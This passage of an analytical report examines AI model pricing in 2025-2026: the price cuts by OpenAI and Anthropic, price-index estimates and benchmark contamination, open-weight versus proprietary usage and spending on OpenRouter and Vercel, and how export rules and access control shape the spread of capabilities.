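Competition from Chinese open-weight models is the most common explanation. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that customers with rising AI bills were switching to Chinese models.

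The first cuts support this account. On July 30, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent and the mid-range Terra's by 20 percent, but did not change the price of Sol, its most capable GPT-5.6 model. The largest cut was at the cheap end, where open-weight models competed most directly. OpenAI made it only three weeks after Luna's launch, and Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart.

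Pressure from DeepSeek is a less convincing explanation for September, when OpenAI halved Luna's input price again even though DeepSeek's prices had already risen. It also doesn't explain the cuts to the most capable models well, since they had no close open-weight rivals. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic explains those cuts better. On August 1, Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) still called Anthropic the clearest holdout from the price war. Nine days later, Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5's introductory price of $2 and $10 permanent. GPT-6 Sol launched at that price on September 22, the same day as the cheaper Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5's cache reads cost 5 percent of its input price, and a week later OpenAI cut GPT-6.1 Sol's cache reads to 5 percent too.

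Both companies also say their models became cheaper to run. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with rewriting low-level code, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, and with experiments that made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. Even if those gains compound, they cut costs by only about 30 percent. The rest of Luna's 80 percent price cut must have come from other savings, which OpenAI does not itemise, or from a lower profit margin.

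Village suggests that proprietary developers also benefit from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can distil its own best model as soon as it is ready, and Claude Haiku 5.5 appeared two weeks after Opus 5.5. The terms of use usually bar rivals from training competing models on those outputs. Distillation could explain why new small models are so capable for their price, but not why the price of a model already on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, was cut.

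Competition probably set the timing of the cuts, and lower running costs made them easier to afford.

### How fast did prices fall overall?

Prices have fallen across the whole market, so whether the gap has widened or narrowed depends on which group's prices fell faster. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold, or 92 percent, a year since 2023. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that list prices per token fell much more slowly, by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent.

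Zhu combined benchmark scores into one capability estimate per model and fitted an equation of this form to about 500 models:

ln(list price) = a + b × capability + month effect + error

The month effect measures how much prices changed for models of the same capability. When Zhu instead followed each model's own price, prices fell only 7 percent a year. Developers rarely changed existing models' prices in this period. They launched better models at similar prices, and a method that follows individual models misses that improvement.

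The two rates differ mainly because Epoch AI tracks the lowest price for a fixed level of performance, while Zhu's index tracks typical prices across the market. If nine equally capable models cost $1 each and a tenth such model launches at $0.10, the lowest price falls by 90 percent, but the geometric average falls by only 21 percent.

That explains only part of the difference, because even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell by just 37 to 57 percent a year, depending on the capability required. Epoch AI also measures the cost of a finished task, which falls when models need fewer tokens, and its estimate starts in 2023. Zhu tried to measure prices per task as well, but could not tell whether they had risen or fallen. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

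Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models entered the data. The largest contributor was the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 in February and OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5 nano in September. Yet in Village's series, open-weight models led at only 7 percent of budget levels at the end of March 2025. R1 generates many reasoning tokens before it answers, which may have made its price advantage smaller per task than per token.

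The index did not fall from January to July 2026, but it ends just as the large price cuts began, so it captures little of their effect. Data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, cover the later months. Woolf reports that by October Vercel's customers paid 43 percent as much per token as in April, although that figure also reflects changes in which models they chose.

### How contaminated benchmarks affect the rate

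Zhu's capability estimates rely on ten older benchmarks to link models from different years. Zhu could check nine of these for signs of contamination (training on the test questions). Six behaved differently for models released in different years, even after allowing for overall capability. Contamination is one possible cause, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

Removing the six barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but it made the measured decline in prices slower. The table shows the result under three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates.

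| Treatment of errors in capability | Annual price fall, all ten benchmarks | Annual price fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the range of plausible capabilities (the main method) | 40% | 29% |
| Estimates adjusted for their uncertainty | 53% | 30% |
| Estimates taken as exact | 59% | 32% |

A ranking shows only which model is better, but the index also depends on how much better it is and what buyers pay for the difference. When Zhu treated the estimates as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.7 times as much with all ten benchmarks, but only 1.6 times as much without the six. Average capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations in both cases, so the same improvement counted as a smaller price cut without the six. Two of the three estimates without them were uncertain enough to be consistent with no fall.

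Regressions of the open-weight discount have a similar weakness, because they also estimate what a benchmark point is worth.

### Why the average gap looks stable

*Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) found no detectable trend in the price gap from models listed in 2023 to those listed in 2026. The analysis was an automated regression on 358 models from OpenRouter's public catalogue. The median blended price was $1.98 for proprietary models and $0.35 for open-weight models, a 5.6-fold gap.

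Anyone can download the catalogue and repeat the calculation in The Stochastic Parrot, but it cannot show how the gap changed because all the prices come from a single day, November 6, 2026. The paper sorts models by the date OpenRouter listed them, so its figure for 2023 is the November 2026 gap between models listed that year and still on sale. It leaves out withdrawn models and all earlier prices, including those from before the 2026 cuts. The estimated trend is also very uncertain. Over the whole period, the data are compatible with the gap having shrunk more than eightfold or having more than doubled.

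The 5.6-fold gap is still useful as a snapshot, and it does not contradict Village's result for the same autumn. The median gives equal weight to each of the catalogue's 206 proprietary models, many of which are expensive or out of date. GPT-6 Luna, at $0.20, costs less than the median open-weight model. Adding it barely changes the proprietary median, but it can replace open-weight models as the best buy across a wide range of budgets.

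## What does the gap mean for the spread of AI capabilities?

Few buyers chose open-weight models in 2025, even when these were cheaper than proprietary models and matched them on benchmarks. Their use grew quickly in 2026 on the platforms that publish data, but most of the money still went to proprietary developers. The spread of a capability also depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up and on who controls access to the cheapest models.

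### Low usage in 2025

Between May and September 2025, open-weight models handled 20.67 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter but brought in 4.18 percent of the revenue, according to Nagle and Yue. In the week of September 14, customers spent about $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on models from DeepSeek, the highest-earning open-weight developer on the platform.

Other studies of the same platform give higher token shares. Demirer and colleagues show the open-weight share rising from 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then falling back to 25 percent by December. They attribute the decline to proprietary models from xAI, such as the low-priced Grok Code Fast 1. Nagle and Yue's weekly figures never went far above 30 percent. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used OpenRouter's own records of 100 trillion tokens in *State of AI* and put the share at about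 a third in late 2025. Free requests may explain some of the difference, since Demirer and colleagues leave them out of some analyses.

Buyers might have avoided open-weight models because they were less capable. To allow for that, Nagle and Yue fitted an equation of this form to usage in July 2025:

ln(tokens) = a + b × ln(price) + c × benchmark scores + d × open + error

The coefficient d ranged from −1.0 to −2.1, so open-weight models had 63 to 88 percent less usage than proprietary models with the same price and scores. Nagle and Yue stress that this is a correlation, and it loses statistical significance when they let the effect of benchmark scores differ between the two groups. Open-weight usage was also split among more models. Demirer and colleagues counted 434 open-weight models on OpenRouter by December 2025, compared with 217 proprietary ones. Even if both groups had handled the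 same total number of tokens, the average open-weight model would have had half as much usage as the average proprietary model.

Nagle and Yue give several reasons a buyer might stay with a more expensive model. The buyer's prompts and software may depend on how that model behaves, it may want an established supplier it can hold responsible, or it may care about reliability that benchmarks don't measure. Some buyers don't know that a better offer exists. Others worry that a Chinese model would leak their data even when it runs on their own machines. The OpenRouter data don't show which of these reasons apply, but records from Microsoft's Azure cloud suggest that habit matters. Demirer and colleagues found that in mid-2025 about half of Azure's business customers used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent more than 90 percent of their tokens to one.

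### What switching would have saved

Nagle and Yue also simulated what would have happened if buyers had cared only about price and benchmark scores. For each week from June to August 2025, they moved all of a proprietary model's tokens to an open-weight model if one was both cheaper and higher-scoring. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among the qualifying models. Spending fell by 57 to 80 percent, with a median of 70.6 percent, and average scores rose by 14 percent.

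Nagle and Yue then applied the median percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025, which gave a saving of $24.8 billion. The dollar figure is much less certain than the percentage. OpenRouter handles about 1 percent of the market or less, and the market estimate comes from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Nagle and Yue read the survey as showing $8.6 billion of spending in the first half of the year. Demirer and colleagues describe Menlo's estimate as rising from $3.5 billion at the start of the year to $8.4 billion by the middle, which sounds more like an annual rate. If it is, and growth continued at the same pace, buyers would have spent about $9.5 billion in 2025 and the saving would have been $6.7 billion.

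In one alternative estimate, Nagle and Yue scale up from OpenAI's sales to get a market of $60.4 billion. But this assumes that OpenAI was earning only $2.0 to $2.4 billion a year from selling access to its models, or about 4 percent of such a market. More likely, OpenAI's customers seldom buy through OpenRouter, in which case the platform's mix of models is a poor guide to the whole market.

The percentage also depends on the simulation's assumption that the replacement model uses the same number of tokens. If open-weight models needed twice as many, the median saving could shrink to 41 percent. The simulation leaves out the cost of switching and everything else buyers value besides price and scores. Nagle and Yue accept this and treat the saving as a measure of how much those other factors are worth to buyers, so it would be wrong to read all $24.8 billion as waste. They argue that OpenRouter's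 users are unusually willing to try open-weight models, which would make the shortfall in usage larger elsewhere.

Buyers could have made some of the same savings by moving to cheaper proprietary models. When Nagle and Yue simulated removing open-weight models from the market, spending rose by only 1.0 to 3.5 percent of OpenRouter's revenue. That suggests open-weight models did little directly to make AI affordable in 2025. But the simulation holds proprietary prices fixed, and they might have been higher without open-weight competition.

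### How usage responds to price

Demirer and colleagues used daily data to compare hosts of the same open-weight model. When a host cut its price by 1 percent relative to the others, it handled about 1.11 percent more of that model's tokens, a price elasticity of −1.11. The standard error implies a range of roughly −0.7 to −1.5. Part of the response is automatic, because OpenRouter sends requests to cheaper hosts by default.

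This elasticity doesn't measure how many buyers would leave a proprietary model for a cheaper open-weight one, or how much total usage would grow if every price fell. A host that halves its price takes customers from other hosts, but if all hosts halve their prices, the extra usage has to come from new demand. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the market-wide elasticity to be well below one in size, so that lower prices would reduce total spending in the short run. The response could be larger over several years, because companies need time to find uses for cheap models.

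Aubakirova and colleagues found only a weak link between price and usage across models, but this comparison mixes the effect of price with that of quality.

### Rapid growth in 2026

Vercel publishes monthly figures for the requests that pass through its gateway. The table combines figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

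| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Implied price per token, relative to other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | at least 66% lower |
| June | 29% | under 4% | at least 90% lower |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 83% lower |
| August | 56% | 14% | 87% lower |

By October 19, the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70 percent, according to heise online (2026). Usage on OpenRouter has shifted similarly. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts the open-weight share there at 69.1 percent in a snapshot from around mid-2026.

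Much of the early growth came from DeepSeek, whose share of the gateway's tokens rose from less than 1 percent in April to a quarter in July. Its cheapest model, V4 Flash, handled more tokens in July than all of Google's models together. Google's share fell from nearly 40 percent to 11 percent over the same months, mostly in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants. Cheap open-weight models were largely replacing cheap proprietary ones, so open-weight models' share of spending barely changed until July. It then more than doubled because customers began to use Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

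Vercel's customers are unusual buyers because they build software and can switch models by changing one line of code. In July, 81 percent of their tokens went to models added to the gateway in the previous six months. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November, models on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks. A bank or hospital that has to approve each new model could not switch that quickly.

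Gateways also miss a great deal of traffic. Tunguz points out in *model release exhaustion* that OpenRouter's rankings exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Gateways don't record the use of models that companies run on their own hardware. Vercel's open-weight figures count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so they leave out Llama and Qwen. Its spending figures use list prices rather than what customers paid.

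Even on Vercel's gateway, adoption of open-weight models was narrower than their share of tokens implies. They handled 29 percent of tokens in June, when only about one in eight enterprise customers had one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

The October figure seems inconsistent with Village's finding that open-weight models offered the best value at only 3 percent of budgets by the end of that month. Timing may explain the difference, because Vercel's monthly reports cover the previous month. The October figure therefore probably describes September, mostly before OpenAI and Anthropic made their largest autumn price cuts on September 22. If Vercel's customers respond to value as quickly as they change models, the open-weight share should have fallen since.

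### The delay before a capability becomes cheap

An open-weight model's low price helps only once the model can do the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail proprietary ones by about four months on average. Mozilla, which has long promoted open-source software, gets 4.4 months using a different measure.

Mozilla's estimate uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. For proprietary models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so over a delay of 4.4 months it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. When the best proprietary model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can handle one of about 7 hours.

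The delay seems to have shortened over time. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models took an average of 27 weeks to match the leading proprietary score on the science test GPQA in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. But GPQA is an old public test, and open-weight models fell further behind when Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October 2026. The delay may be longer than four months for difficult work that resembles the newer tests.

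Suppose a proprietary model is the first to perform some task, at a price of $10, and an open-weight model does it equally well four months later. At the April 2026 discounts of 50 to 83 percent, the open-weight model would cost between $1.70 and $5.00. Epoch AI's estimate that costs fall 13-fold a year gives a similar price of $4.25 after four months. At that rate, a buyer who can afford only $1 has to wait about 11 months. Capabilities therefore reach poorer buyers well after the first open-weight model matches the leader, and a price cut by a proprietary developer can shorten the wait as much as a new open-weight release.

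Prices can keep falling for years. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years.

### Open and controlled access

Cheap models bring a capability to more people whether they are open-weight or proprietary, but the developer keeps a different amount of control in each case. The price studies do not track who gains access, so this comparison is an inference from how companies sell the models.

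Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Users can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safeguards, and run it without anyone else seeing their requests. Hardware is still a barrier for the largest models. Stored at four bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up 800 gigabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Most users therefore rent access from a host, which can refuse a customer or keep records. But if one host refuses, the customer can try another or rent machines and run the model themselves.

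A proprietary developer can watch for misuse, block particular users or withdraw a model. In June 2026, an export-control suspension took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks. Its daily volume on Vercel's gateway recovered almost completely after it returned on July 1, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had not used it before, so many earlier users had apparently switched to something else. A similar order could stop a developer from publishing new weights, but it could not disable copies people had already downloaded. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open-weight models in mid-2026 and decided against it.

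This lack of control also has benefits. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A cheaper proprietary service would not help these farmers, because they could not connect to it.

The price cuts of late 2026 probably moved some ordinary buyers towards models that developers can monitor. They would have much less effect on people who want to avoid monitoring, since they would choose an open-weight model even if it cost more. Lower proprietary prices therefore widen access without making open-weight models less available.

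### Commodity or premium product?

Some observers expect open-weight models to turn AI into a commodity, which buyers choose almost entirely on price. A leaked Google memo argued in 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. Nagle and Yue expect companies to eventually adopt open-weight models, as they did open-source software. Vercel's July data give this view some support. Customers began using Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 for complex agent work that had previously gone to proprietary models. The four largest proprietary developers' share of spending fell to 89 percent, after at least seven months at 93 percent or more.

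Other evidence suggests a lasting premium. In July 2026, Anthropic received 65 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway for 30 percent of the tokens. Its tokens cost 4.4 times as much, on average, as other companies' tokens. In coding, the largest use, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80 percent of the spending. Anthropic's share of all spending was still 64 percent in August, when open-weight models handled most of the tokens. Buyers were also quick to pay more for new models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models two days after it became available on the gateway on September 3.

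Vercel slightly overstates how easy it is to switch models when it argues that customers must be paying for capability because nothing locks them in. Changing the line of code that names a model is easy, but rewriting and retesting prompts that a team has tuned for Claude takes more work.

The two views are compatible if each capability becomes a commodity after some months while developers keep charging a premium for the newest one. The premium lasts only as long as valuable work needs the newest models, and much work does not need them. At the end of 2025, at least nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models that scored well below the best one available, according to Demirer and colleagues. People used much more capable models for coding than for translation, so the premium may last longest for coding. But the September price cuts suggest that competition among proprietary developers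 can also reduce it.

Commoditisation also needs a steady supply of new open-weight models, and most of the leading ones come from China. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres to get around import limits. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

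If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Its customers would wait about three months longer for a cheap version of each new capability. The effect on the whole market would be smaller if other developers released models in between, and Mozilla notes that a major US developer returned to publishing weights in mid-2026. The rule would not affect models already downloaded, but it could give proprietary developers longer to charge a premium for each new capability.
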